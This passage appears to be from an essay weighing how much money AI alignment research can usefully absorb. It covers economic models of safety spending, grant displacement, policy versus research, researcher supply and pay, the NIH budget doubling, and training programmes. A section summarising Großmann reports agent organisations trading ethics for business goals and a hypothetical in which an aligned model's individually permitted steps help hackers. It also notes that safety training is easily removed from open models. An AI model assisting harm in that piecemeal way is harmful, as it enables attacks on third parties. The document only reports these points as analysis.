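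The corrected calculation still supports heavy spending if the initial risk is higher. At a risk of 10 percent, with the other assumptions unchanged, it gives the same 15.8 percent of GDP that Jones found for a risk of 1 percent. At a risk of 5 percent it gives 8.3 percent of GDP, and below about 2.4 percent it gives zero. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those estimates can still use his model to defend enormous budgets, but the corrected version no longer supports his more surprising claim that a 1 percent risk is enough to justify them.

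### The price of complete safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different method and reach even larger figures. They assume a society will develop transformative AI whatever happens, and calculate the share of consumption it would give up every year, forever, to be certain that the AI was safe. To avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, it would give up 87.5 percent.

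They use a logarithmic measure of welfare, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The share of consumption worth giving up is then

1 − exp[−p(ln C₀ + g/ρ)]

where p is the chance of extinction, C₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, g is the growth rate with AI and ρ is the discount rate. With growth of 30 percent a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, g/ρ is 10. To arrive at 87.5 percent, ln C₀ has to be about 10.8, so people today must consume about 47,000 times the survival minimum. That multiple is far too high. If people consumed 50 times the minimum, the answer would fall to about 75 percent. It would still be very high, because most of the value at stake would come from the rapid growth that a safe AI is supposed to bring.

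Growiec and Prettner find that society would also pay a lot to avoid smaller risks. At the same growth and discount rates, it would give up about a quarter of its consumption to avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1 percent chance of extinction 50 years later. The figure is at least 12 percent at all the rates they tried. If people are more averse to risk than the logarithmic measure implies, which Growiec and Prettner think realistic, society would either give up almost everything or prefer not to build the AI at all.

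These are prices for removing the risk completely, and the model doesn't link research spending to the chance of extinction. Growiec and Prettner still conclude that underinvestment in safety and alignment research is "colossal", and compare their results with an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Spending has grown a great deal since then, but it is still tiny compared with a quarter of world consumption. However much people would pay to remove the risk, the conclusion needs evidence that the research works.

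### How effective the spending would have to be

Jones includes effectiveness as an assumption. He chose his baseline for ξ and then tried values from 0 to 99 percent. The assumption is easier to judge for a sum that a donor might really spend. American GDP is about $31 trillion a year, so the baseline implies that $1 billion would lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 9 million. That spending would have to lower it by about 1 in 3.8 million to be worth its cost to Americans, at Jones's value of life.

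Nobody knows which side of that line alignment research falls on. If the next $1 billion a year lowered the risk by 1 in 100,000, it would be worth about 38 times its cost. In that case, even if the marginal return halved with every doubling of spending, as in the pessimistic estimate discussed earlier, the United States should keep increasing the budget to about $38 billion a year. The last dollar would then achieve a thirty-eighth of what a dollar achieves now and would still be worth spending. If the next $1 billion lowered the risk by only 1 in 10 million, it would not be worth spending.

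Both guesses are compatible with everything the field has published about its progress, so the economic models can't settle whether alignment research is productive. They do show how little the research has to achieve to be worth the money, which is useful to anyone who already thinks it achieves something.

Jones's curve also leaves out the crowding that worries sceptics. In his model, spending $31 billion, a thousandth of American GDP, reduces the marginal return by less than 0.1 percent, whereas in the logarithmic example, going from $1 billion to $31 billion a year reduces the marginal return by 97 percent. His function might describe a national effort over many years fairly well, but it's a poor guide to whether a small field could use 30 times its present budget next year.

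### From a national budget to a donor's next dollar

Jones's estimate of what society should spend covers anything that reduces the risk, so even a reliable figure would include more than alignment research. The 4 percent of GDP in his Covid comparison was mostly output lost because people stayed at home. Similarly, if countries gave up some growth by slowing the development of AI, that loss would count towards his total even if researchers received no money. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and in his interview with Gilson he also compares the control of advanced AI with the international agreements on nuclear weapons.

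The calculation also suits governments better than donors. A government can tax everyone who would benefit from lower risk, and can reasonably pay for any project whose benefits to its citizens exceed its cost. A donor has a limited sum and wants the best use for it, so a project may be a poor choice for a donor even if its benefits exceed its cost.

A project that costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.8 million just passes the test for the United States. If extinction would kill all eight billion people alive, the project saves about 2,100 lives on average, at roughly $470,000 each. A donor who could save a life for $5,000 through a health charity would save almost a hundred times as many lives per dollar that way. To match the charity, the $1 billion project would have to lower the risk by 1 in 40,000. The earlier project, which lowered the risk by 1 in 100,000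 and was worth 38 times its cost to the United States, would not match it.

Donors who care about future generations will accept a much smaller reduction in risk, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing. That makes safety work more attractive than health charities, but it doesn't favour alignment research over other safety work. The same donor could pay for better computer security at AI companies or for people who advise governments, and the models don't estimate which would reduce the risk most.

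## Whether alignment money should come on top of other safety work

Some people who want more money for alignment research say it should increase the total amount of safety work rather than replace other funders' money or draw people away from other safety projects. A large research programme can also take computing power from other uses, though that matters mostly inside AI companies.

Whether a grant is additive depends on how other funders and employers respond to it, but an additive grant isn't necessarily the best use of the money. Even if an alignment project hires only newcomers and nobody else would fund it, a donor might do more good by paying for policy work, computer security or advocacy. A grant that only lets another funder withdraw can still be worthwhile if that funder then pays for something equally good.

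### Counting what a grant adds

Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a new alignment group, which uses it to fill 20 posts at $500,000 each, including computing and overheads. Without the gift, other funders would have given the group $4 million, enough for eight of those posts. The group recruits eight of its 20 staff from other safety organisations.

The gift creates only 12 extra posts at the group, because the other funders would have paid for the rest. Safety work as a whole still gains 20 posts if those funders spend their $4 million on other safety work at the same cost per post, but only 12 if they spend it on malaria nets.

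The organisations that lost staff still have the money for those salaries, so they can hire newcomers. However, a newcomer may need years to become as useful as the person who left. If the organisations leave the jobs empty, and every group recruits 40 percent of its staff from within the field, only 60 percent of the new posts go to people new to the field.

| What other funders do with their $4 million | New people if former employers refill the jobs | New people if the jobs stay empty |
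|---|---|---|
| Spend it on other safety work | 20 ($0.5 million each) | 12 ($0.8 million each) |
| Spend it outside AI safety | 12 ($0.8 million each) | 7 ($1.4 million each) |

The group could truthfully report 20 hires in all four cases. A donor who looked only at alignment research could also miss a loss elsewhere. If the eight recruits used to work on computer security, their move to alignment leaves that field with eight fewer people.

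Data on this kind of displacement in AI safety are poor. An audit excerpted alongside the forum post *donate less to ai safety* covered 17 programmes that train people for the field. None had published a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected, and those that estimated their own effect did so by asking participants. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many graduates would have entered the field anyway.

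### What economists have found

Displacement of money is easier to study, because governments have subsidised company research for decades. In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 33 sets of results on whether companies cut their own research budgets when governments fund research. In 11 of them, public money replaced private money on balance. They called the findings "ambivalent" and declined to combine them into a single estimate, because the subsidies, industries and countries differed so much.

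Displacement appeared in 9 of the 19 studies of individual firms or parts of firms, but in only 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries and economies. The wider studies may reflect a real benefit, since knowledge from a subsidised project can lead other firms to invest. But David and colleagues also give a less encouraging explanation, which is that the supply of scientists grows slowly, so government spending on research raises their pay. Companies then spend more on the scientists they already employ, and their research budgets can rise along with the government's even if they do no extra research. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that American government research spending had raised the pay of scientists and engineers.

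Rising pay could mislead anyone who judges alignment funding by its total. Suppose existing funders spend $600 million a year on salaries and a wealthy newcomer bids up pay by 10 percent. The existing funders must find another $60 million to keep the same people. Total spending would then rise by more than the newcomer's gift, as if the gift had attracted other funding instead of displacing it, but the extra $60 million would buy no additional research.

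David and colleagues also describe when displacement is likely. Officials who want a high success rate tend to choose projects with good commercial prospects, which companies would have funded anyway. A subsidy is more likely to add its full amount to research spending when the firm cannot raise money elsewhere. Much the same applies to philanthropy, where a donor who backs the most admired alignment group probably displaces more money than one who backs a good group that others have overlooked.

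Basic research has a better record. Andrew Toole found that when the stock of publicly funded basic medical research grew by 10 percent, American drug companies raised their own research spending by about 5 percent. That response took six to eight years, so a similar one would be of little use to a funder who expects AI to transform the world sooner.

Later work is more favourable to subsidies. Becker, in *Public R&D Policies and Private R&D Investment*, reports that newer studies typically find that public money stimulates private research. But a study of several rich countries found that the benefit grew with the size of the subsidy and then shrank, and that beyond some level subsidies reduced private spending. Those levels were specific to the countries studied and can't be applied exactly to alignment, but the finding is a reason not to assume that very large sums will work well just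 because moderate ones did.

Donors may also displace one another more than governments displace companies. A company does research for profit and will often want its own results whatever the government pays for. Two philanthropists who both want to prevent an AI catastrophe may rank projects similarly, so each has reason to give less to a project the other funds. Some small donors conclude that their gifts only save a large foundation money. tlevin (2024) disputes this in *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, arguing that small donors still have several ways to reduce the risk.

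### A grant with a queue behind it

OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project looks like a good example of additive funding. The fund already had a large pool of proposals that experts had reviewed, and OpenAI said its money would let the fund support more of them without changing how it selected projects. At the fund's average cost per project, the grant pays for about 12 more.

It probably displaced few staff as well. The fund supports work in subjects such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, and many researchers in those subjects have never worked for a safety organisation. OpenAI paid outsiders partly because its own methods might fail. It said that companies have no special advantage in many kinds of inquiry, and that the field needs ideas that don't all rest on the same assumptions.

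Even in this case, it is unclear whether OpenAI's $7.5 million grant increased total spending on alignment research. Another backer might have filled the gap if OpenAI had not, and OpenAI didn't say how it would otherwise have used the money. If it would have spent the money on its own alignment staff, the grant moved research out of the company without increasing the total. That could still be an improvement if outside researchers do explore what the company neglects.

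A grant of this kind works only while there are vetted proposals waiting for funding. If a donor offered the fund £1 billion, many times its present size, it would run out of vetted proposals almost at once.

### Why policy needs research

The best reason to keep alignment research from competing with policy work for money is that a law can only require methods that exist. A legislature can order companies to check their models for hidden goals, but the order achieves little if no one knows how to detect them. Lawmakers could instead forbid the release of any model until its maker proves it safe. That might push companies to do the research themselves, but it wouldn't remove the need for the research.

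Alignment research matters even to people who want to halt AI development. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as wanting a halt "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved." A halt on those terms would never end if nobody paid for the research.

Some supporters of this view call for very large sums. The forum post *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* urges funders to aim for $1 billion to $50 billion a year across AI safety within two or three years, because powerful AI may arrive soon. It recommends higher pay and faster growth at existing organisations, and much greater use of AI systems as researchers.

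Alignment research also depends on other safety work, since an alignment method protects nobody if companies don't use it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers have a 20 percent chance of developing adequate methods in time, and companies have a 50 percent chance of using them if they exist. The chance that both happen is 10 percent. A grant that raises the 20 percent to 22 lifts the overall chance to 11 percent. The same money spent on policy might raise the 50 percent to 54, which lifts the overall chance to 10.8 percent. The research grant helps more, even though it adds fewer percentage points, because it raises the smaller chance by 10 percent of its original value, while the policy grant raises the larger one by only 8 percent. Research is indispensable, but that doesn't entitle it to an unlimited budget, because adoption is indispensable too. A donor still has to ask which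 of the two chances the next dollar would raise by the larger proportion.

Policy and security can also reduce risk without new alignment methods. Governments can restrict the sale of advanced chips or ban particular uses of AI. Better security can stop criminals from stealing a model, which matters even if the model is well aligned. Großmann cites a study that found it fairly easy to remove the safety training from models whose inner workings are public, and a thief could presumably do the same to a stolen model.

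### The case for political work

Sophie Kim, an AI policy researcher, thinks the next large sums should go mainly to politics. In an essay first published in her newsletter, The Counterfactual, she argues that a field with a few thousand people cannot absorb billions of dollars for research. She also argues that without legislation, companies can ignore whatever the research produces, which makes every technical advance "effectively optional".

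Kim thinks political work doesn't have the same capacity problem, because the industries that would do it already exist. A large film costs $200 million to $300 million to make and market, a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs $10 million, and Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion. She wants donors to pay for films, advertising, polling, lobbying and election campaigns, and for coalitions with parents, workers, environmentalists and others who already have complaints about AI. Most Americans tell pollsters that they favour safety rules, but few base their votes on them. In a spring 2026 Yale poll, 24 percent of voters rated AI an important issue, compared with 84 percent for the cost of living.

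Her companion essay, *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, compares the two sides' lobbying. Eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the larger figure seems to cover all of the companies' lobbying and the smaller covers only one group. Anthropic alone gave $20 million to another group that favours safety laws. But even if the companies spent only a tenth of the $105 million on AI, they outspent the Action Fund by more than 30 to 1.

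Kim's argument also implies that an individual who pays for lobbying is unlikely to displace a foundation's money. American tax law lets charities lobby only a little and bars them from supporting candidates, while "social welfare" organisations may lobby without limit. Most private foundations avoid funding social welfare organisations because the rules for doing so are onerous, and Kim believes that Coefficient Giving is cautious about them to protect its reputation.

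Some readers thought Kim had overstated the neglect of policy work. She had counted three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025. A commenter named five more, each above $1 million, and she conceded that searching the list for the word "policy" was not thorough. Another commenter said that advocacy groups registered as charities are also short of money, which suggests that large funders' dislike of advocacy matters more than the groups' legal form.

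The tax rules also make political giving more expensive. Kim works through the case of a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity. The first 0.5 percent of income, $25,000, is not deductible, and the donor saves 35 percent of the remaining $975,000:

$1,000,000 − 0.35 × $975,000 = $658,750

For the same personal cost, a lobbying group would receive $658,750, so each dollar it gets must do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar of research to be equally worthwhile. Employer matching can raise that multiple a lot. Kim says that matching programmes mostly cannot support lobbying groups. If this is true of Anthropic's, a long-serving employee with a three-to-one match could get $4 million to a research charity, and each dollar to the lobbying group would then have to do about six times as much good. She adds that the calculation changes for people who give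 shares, as many at Anthropic will.

Kim's claim that research goes unused without laws is too strong. Every leading company trains its chatbots on human judgements of their answers, a technique that came out of alignment research. They adopted it because it made their products better, not because a law required it. Her claim does hold for methods that make a model slower, more expensive or less capable, and those may well be the ones that matter most. Michael Dickens reviewed 77 organisations for the think tank Rethink Priorities and similarly concluded that technical and policy research on safety helps only when companies and governments act on it.

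Politics may also be less able to use billions well than Kim suggests. The $105 million of lobbying, the $125 million held by the AI industry's main political fund and the $65 million that Meta is spending on state elections total about $295 million. Matching that would cost a fraction of the sums she has in mind, so most of the money would have to go to media and campaigning, and there is little evidence that this would work. *The AI Doc*, a well-reviewed documentary with an Oscar-winning director, sold roughly 64,000 tickets. Kim contrasts it with *The Social Dilemma*, which reached 100 million households on Netflix, but she doesn't show that the larger audience led to any law.

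She would still fund research, by hiring senior researchers away from capabilities work, building computing clusters for safety work and offering prizes for solving major technical problems. Her disagreement with people who put research first is largely about what to do with the money that research cannot use yet.

### Doubts about alignment itself

Großmann, a computer scientist at a German research centre, questions why alignment should have priority at all. He first argues that people disagree about what they want from AI, that their wishes change, and that using AI may itself change those wishes. A system that stays the same could therefore become misaligned as people's wishes change.

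Großmann argues that even with an agreed target, nobody could guarantee that a complex system would meet it in every situation. He cites mathematical results showing that, for sufficiently general kinds of AI system, no procedure can always decide whether a system has a given alignment property. Rare failures would then add up, since a system that handled a billion requests a day and failed on one in a million would fail a thousand times a day.

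For donors, Großmann's most important argument is that well-behaved systems can do harm in combination. He describes an experiment in which researchers built organisations out of AI agents whose models had been trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions scored worse on ethics. Großmann also imagines a small group of hackers who give up on a target because its software is unfamiliar. An aligned model could explain the software, interpret the logs and adapt some code. Each of these steps is permissible on its own, but together they might make the attack possible.

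If Großmann is right that such interactions will be a major source of harm, spending on alignment research can reduce only part of the danger. Suppose half the danger comes from systems that each do what their users intend. Perfectly aligning every individual model would then leave that half in place. Großmann would put resources into monitoring AI's effects on society and making institutions more resilient, and he warns that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay measures that people need now.

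The paper's title claims more than its argument supports. Großmann acknowledges that the mathematical results concern worst cases and that researchers can solve narrower problems. He calls alignment "an important form of risk control" and says that research on it has value. An engineer can make a bridge much safer without being able to guarantee that it will never fall. A donor needs to know how much the next dollar would reduce risk, and Großmann gives no estimate of this for either alignment or resilience. His argument counts against treating alignment as a problem that researchers will one day solve completely, but it gives little reason to think that further research is a worse use of money than his alternatives.

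### Two falling returns

Leicht gives several reasons to think that a glut of money would hurt politics as well as research, which complicates the comparison between the two. Candidates have already begun to avoid the subject of AI because of the industry's conspicuous spending. On the safety side, only a few organisations in Washington are ready to take large gifts, and most of them follow the same strategy.

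Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, a draft from one Democrat and one Republican in the House of Representatives. It would have turned the strictest state laws on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre, in return for overriding many other state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against the Democrat, Lori Trahan. Leicht admits he liked the draft and doubts it would have passed anyway. He worries that other politicians will now expect attacks if they propose a compromise. More money for the same few groups would make such attacks more frequent, so he wants donors to build a wider range of organisations before the money arrives.

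Secrecy about donors could do further damage. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic, for passing at least $5.5 million to election funds in a way that hides the original donors. Kim says her programme would rely on named donors and open advocacy, but the organisations she recommends are not legally required to name their donors.

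Donors therefore have to compare two returns that both fall as spending rises, so the better choice depends on the size of the gift. Suppose that research now gets $1 billion a year and political work gets $100 million, that returns to both are logarithmic, and that the next dollar does five times as much good in political work as in research. If R and P are yearly spending in billions, the marginal returns are 1/R for research and 0.5/P for political work. Donors do best by giving every extra dollar to political work until P reaches 0.5, where the two returns are equal. After that, they do best by keeping total research spending at twice political spending, which keeps the returns equal.

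| Extra money per year | To political work | To research |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $600 million | $400 million |
| $10 billion | $3.6 billion | $6.4 billion |

On these assumptions, Kim's advice is right for someone who gives $100,000 but wrong for a group of donors with $10 billion. The group should give most of its money to research, even though it agrees with her about where the next dollar should go. This result depends on political returns falling smoothly, and Leicht's account suggests that they might not. If political spending above $500 million a year did more harm than good, donors should stop funding political work after the first $400 million of new money, and it could not absorb the billions that research cannot use.

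## How many researchers more money can bring in

How much money alignment research can use depends largely on how many people donors can attract to the field. Donors can raise salaries, pay for training or help people start organisations, and these take different amounts of time.

Higher pay is the fastest way to bring in researchers, since a group can make a better offer this week. But the people it can hire immediately are mostly those who already know the work, including staff of other safety organisations.

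Training takes longer. MATS, a fellowship based in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, opened applications for its summer 2026 programme in December 2025. It finished choosing fellows in early April, and the fellowship ran from June to August. Fellows could then seek an extension of 6 to 12 months. Someone who applied in December and took the extension will finish 14 to 20 months after applying.

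Mentors and managers take even longer to develop, because most of them first have to become good researchers. Founders are hard to produce on any schedule. A funder can approve a grant to a new organisation within days, but its founder then has to recruit from the same pool as everyone else.

### What higher pay buys

Spending on researchers is their number multiplied by their average pay, so it can double without any increase in the number of researchers. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, uses this point to criticise American research subsidies. If the number of scientists is fixed, all the extra money goes into pay.

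The number of alignment researchers isn't fixed, so it helps to ask how strongly it responds to pay. Let L be the number of researchers and w their pay, and suppose that

L = A·wᵉ

The exponent e is the elasticity of supply. If e is 1, a 10 percent pay rise brings in 10 percent more researchers. If e is 0.5, it brings in about 5 percent more. A stands for everything else that affects the number, such as how many people have the right training and have heard of the field. Total spending on pay is S = wL. Solving the first equation for w and substituting gives

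L = A^(1/(1+e)) · S^(e/(1+e))

| Elasticity e | Extra researchers if spending doubles | Rise in pay if spending doubles | Researchers if spending rises 30-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | no change |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% | 3.1 times as many |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 5.5 times as many |
| 2 | 59% | 26% | 9.7 times as many |
| 4 | 74% | 15% | 15 times as many |

An extra researcher costs more than one salary because employers who offer newcomers more usually have to raise existing staff's pay too. The full cost is w(1 + 1/e), where w is the salary and e is the percentage increase in the number of researchers when salaries rise by 1%. At a salary of $300,000, one more researcher costs $600,000 if e is 1 and $900,000 if e is 0.5.

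Rising pay alone can therefore produce the falling returns that sceptics worry about. If e is 1, the number of researchers grows with the square root of spending, so the marginal return falls in proportion to 1/√S even if every newcomer is as good as existing researchers. If e is 0.5, the marginal return falls faster, and doubling the budget reduces it to 63 percent of its previous level. Any shortage of easy problems would reduce the return further.

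The calculation covers only salaries. Spending on computing doesn't push up researchers' pay, and donors can also spend money to raise A. If A and the salary budget both double, the number of researchers doubles and pay stays the same.

Romer wanted governments to do something similar by paying for more training places and fellowships. He also thought students knew too little about pay to respond to it. His assistant asked 60 leading American graduate departments in science, mathematics and engineering for information, and none sent figures on what their graduates earned, though seven of ten business schools did. Many engineers and mathematicians may know just as little about salaries in alignment, and telling them would cost much less than raising everyone's pay.

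### What happened when governments spent more

The best-known warning about pay comes from Goolsbee (1998), *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, which compared American government research spending with the wages of scientists and engineers in a large household survey. Pay rose especially sharply for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Postrel (1999), *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, which also reports that civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such gains. That contrast makes it more likely that the spending caused the rise.

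Postrel writes that most of the money went into higher salaries, but Goolsbee himself concludes only that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50 percent too high. That would leave two-thirds to three-quarters of the estimated effect.

Later evidence is more encouraging. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, summarises a study by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, who found that a 10 percent rise in public defence research led companies to increase their own research spending by 4.3 percent. They used data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms. To separate cause from coincidence, they looked at changes in research spending that followed from defence budgets. The study's abstract, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, adds that companies employed more researchers rather than just paying the same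 ones more.

Neither study gives an elasticity that donors could apply to alignment. The American government paid for a large share of all research in the country, so its spending could change pay across a whole profession. Alignment is small compared with the pool of engineers it could recruit from. If 3,000 people work on AI safety and 300,000 engineers elsewhere have relevant skills (an invented figure), the field could double by attracting 1 percent of them. That suggests a higher elasticity than that of the scientists Goolsbee studied. But the engineers best suited to alignment research often work for frontier companies, which can make counteroffers.

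### The doubling of the NIH budget

The closest precedent for a sudden, large increase in research funding is the doubling of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. The NIH is the main funder of American biomedical research. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines how the increase affected people in the field.

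The budget grew by 76 percent after adjusting for consumer prices, and by 66 percent after adjusting for the prices that biomedical researchers pay for staff and supplies. Researchers' costs therefore rose only about 6 percent relative to consumer prices, so most of the money can't have gone to higher pay. Foreign scientists probably helped to keep pay down. They accounted for much of the growth in postdocs (recent doctorates working in someone else's laboratory), and about half of them had trained outside the United States.

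Even so, the number of researchers grew much more slowly than the budget. Postdocs in the biological sciences increased by 18 percent, while the number of principal investigators, who run the laboratories, barely changed. NIH made its grants larger as well as more numerous. Adding up the figures for first-time and experienced applicants shows what happened to its standard research grants:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
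|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Grants awarded | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Share of applications that succeeded | 31% | 30% | 21% |

After 2003, Congress almost stopped increasing NIH's budget. By 2007 its real value had fallen by 6.6 percent measured against consumer prices, and by 10.9 percent measured against the prices researchers paid. People the boom had drawn into the field were competing for fewer grants than NIH had awarded before it began. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s had found academic jobs, but only 20 to 30 percent of those in the 2000s could expect a job in academic research.

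Freeman and Van Reenen found little sign that the money had produced more science, though nobody knows what would have happened without it. The number of American biomedical publications kept growing at a steady rate, and their share of all American science articles didn't rise. Most scientists believed the doubling had sped up discovery, and Freeman and Van Reenen accept that the research may have improved in ways a count of articles would miss.

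They think NIH would have done better to grow more slowly. In their model, disruption rises faster than the number of people hired, so opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the expansion, adding 1,000 researchers to a field in one year causes five times as much total disruption as adding 200 a year for five years.

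Fast growth also leaves newcomers with fewer openings later. Suppose a field of 1,000 people loses 5 percent of them each year. To double in one year, it must hire 1,050 people, but after that it needs only 100 a year to replace those who leave. Openings fall by about 90 percent just as the newly trained start looking for permanent jobs. If the field instead doubles over five years, growing by the same number each year, it hires 250 to 290 people a year before hiring drops to 100.

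Alignment funding is growing faster than the NIH budget did. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building are set to rise about sixfold in two years. The field also depends heavily on one funder, as American biomedicine did. Alignment trainees have better alternatives than biomedical postdocs had, because AI companies will hire many of them, but alignment still loses a researcher who leaves for a product team.

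In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter article in Issues in Science and Technology, Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding to each grant a sum that the university must save and use to support its researchers when budgets level off. Private donors could do the same, and a donor whose fortune consists of AI shares has good reason to do so while share prices are high.

### Whether grants change what scientists do

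A new grant adds little if the scientist would have done the same work anyway. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren measured how much NIH grants add by comparing scientists who narrowly won one between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be almost equally able, so any difference in their later work is probably due to the grant. In the version published in 2011, a grant of about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7 percent. Freeman and Van Reenen note that the effect was larger for younger scientists.

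Jacob and Lefgren think many of the rejected applicants found money elsewhere. If so, the 7 percent figure reflects the number of other funders more than the value of research. Alignment has few large funders, and a newcomer they all reject may go into other work. A grant to such a person could add far more than 7 percent.

Donors who hope to attract established scientists must also persuade them to change topics, which can be expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined how far scientists would move from their usual work to compete for NIH grants reserved for particular topics. It found that even a small change of topic took a substantial amount of money. However, the targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

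The scientists Myers studied already had laboratories, staff and reputations in their subjects, while many alignment researchers start with none of these. A student choosing a first topic gives up much less. Some people may also be moved more by the claim that everyone's survival is at stake than by a grant, and NIH's targeted calls usually came with no such claim. The cost of switching that Myers found is therefore a better guide to hiring professors than to hiring students.

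Progress may also grow less than proportionally with the number of researchers. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), compared research effort with results in several industries. They found that doubling the number of components on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Alignment is a younger field than chip-making and lacks its precise measure of success, so nobody can say whether alignment research has started to become less productive. If it has, that loss compounds the effect of pay. For example, if doubling the budget brought in 41 percent more researchers and progress rose with the square root of their number, the field would make only 19 percent more progress.

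### What training programmes have produced

Training programmes provide the clearest evidence from within the field. One of them, MATS, had 631 alumni by August 2026. It reported that 75 percent of those who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security, and that 10 percent had co-founded still-active AI safety startups. Its summer 2026 programme was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

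An earlier MATS announcement gave a slightly higher figure, with 80 percent of those who finished before 2025 working in safety or security. The later figure may be lower only because some recent graduates were still looking for work. Like the figures from other training programmes, both lack a comparison group. The August announcement also leaves out the number of applicants, so it doesn't show how many good candidates MATS turns away.

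If MATS ran two programmes a year with 120 fellows each and 75 percent stayed in the field, it would add 180 people a year, or 6 percent of a field of 3,000. Even if nobody left and the number it trained grew as fast as the field, MATS alone would need about 12 years to double the field. Much faster growth would require many more such programmes or hiring a lot of experienced people directly from other work.

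Money for fellows is unlikely to be the main obstacle to bringing in more researchers. In the winter 2027 programme, fellows receive $6,400 a month for three months, and those on a technical track can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. A 12-month extension adds about $92,000 in stipends. The total is about $160,000 a person, before housing, meals, staff and any computing during the extension. Even if only three-quarters of fellows stay in the field, each one who stays costs about $210,000 on this count. That is less than a year's pay at many frontier companies, and training newcomers doesn't force anyone to raise the salaries of existing staff.

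MATS raised its stipend for the three months from $15,000 in summer 2026 to $19,200 in winter 2027, an increase of 28 percent. That may attract stronger applicants, but it doesn't create more places. MATS needs more mentors to add places, and its largest programme has almost as many mentors as fellows, so it can't double its intake just by doubling the stipend budget.

Some of the people donors train will go to work for AI companies. According to an unofficial copy of Anthropic's page about its fellowship, more than 80 percent of the first group produced papers and more than 40 percent then joined Anthropic full-time. Those who joined may well do alignment research there, but a nonprofit that hopes to hire from such a programme has to compete with the company that runs it.

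### What it would cost to match company pay

Donors could also try to hire the best-paid people in AI. The forum post *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* estimated in 2025 how much this might cost "in the most extremely optimistic world". Fifty exceptional people might accept $100 million a year each, the amount Meta had offered some of its recruits. Another 200 less senior people might accept $10 million a year each. The total would be $7 billion a year.

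The sum pays for only 250 people, at an average of $28 million. At $500,000 for an ordinary research job, the same money would pay for 14,000 jobs, several times as many as the whole field has. There aren't enough researchers to fill them, which is why the post suggests trying high salaries only once cheaper opportunities have run out. But the comparison shows that the size of a budget is a poor guide to how much research it pays for. Someone who costs $100 million a year has to contribute as much as 200 ordinary researchers to be an equally good use of the money.

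A few researchers might be worth very high pay. One person who finds the right approach can save hundreds of others from years of wasted work, and a donor who hires a leading capability researcher also takes that person away from making AI more powerful. But it is hard to know whom to hire. According to the post, people who excel at capability research may lack the skills or enthusiasm for safety work, so a record of building strong models is an uncertain guide.

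The best candidates may not come. Many are loyal to their employers, and the most valuable already have more money than they need. According to the post, Meta's enormous offers didn't seem to attract much top talent. The post also cites management capacity as the reason for stopping at 200 junior hires, and predicts that the price of hiring will rise with the value of AI companies.

Anthropic's share listing has probably made its staff even harder to recruit with higher pay. Someone who already has $50 million gains little from another million a year. But they can afford to join a nonprofit at a tenth of their salary, or to start one without taking a salary. For the richest researchers, pay may matter less than good colleagues, an interesting problem and enough computing power to work on it.

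The post also suggests buying researchers the right to stay in the United States. A special residence permit costs $1 million, and the post's guess is that about 100 safety researchers might need one, for a total of $100 million. Most of them already work in the field, so the permits would mainly keep the field from losing people. A permit would be good value for a researcher who would otherwise have to leave a team that depended on them, but not for anyone likely to get an ordinary visa.

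### Bringing in mathematicians

Jacob Tsimerman's new institute is trying to recruit people who were probably never motivated mainly by money. Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, announced in July 2026, just after winning his Fields Medal, that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI, in *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that he wanted to use the publicity to direct people into AI safety. In September he instead co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley.

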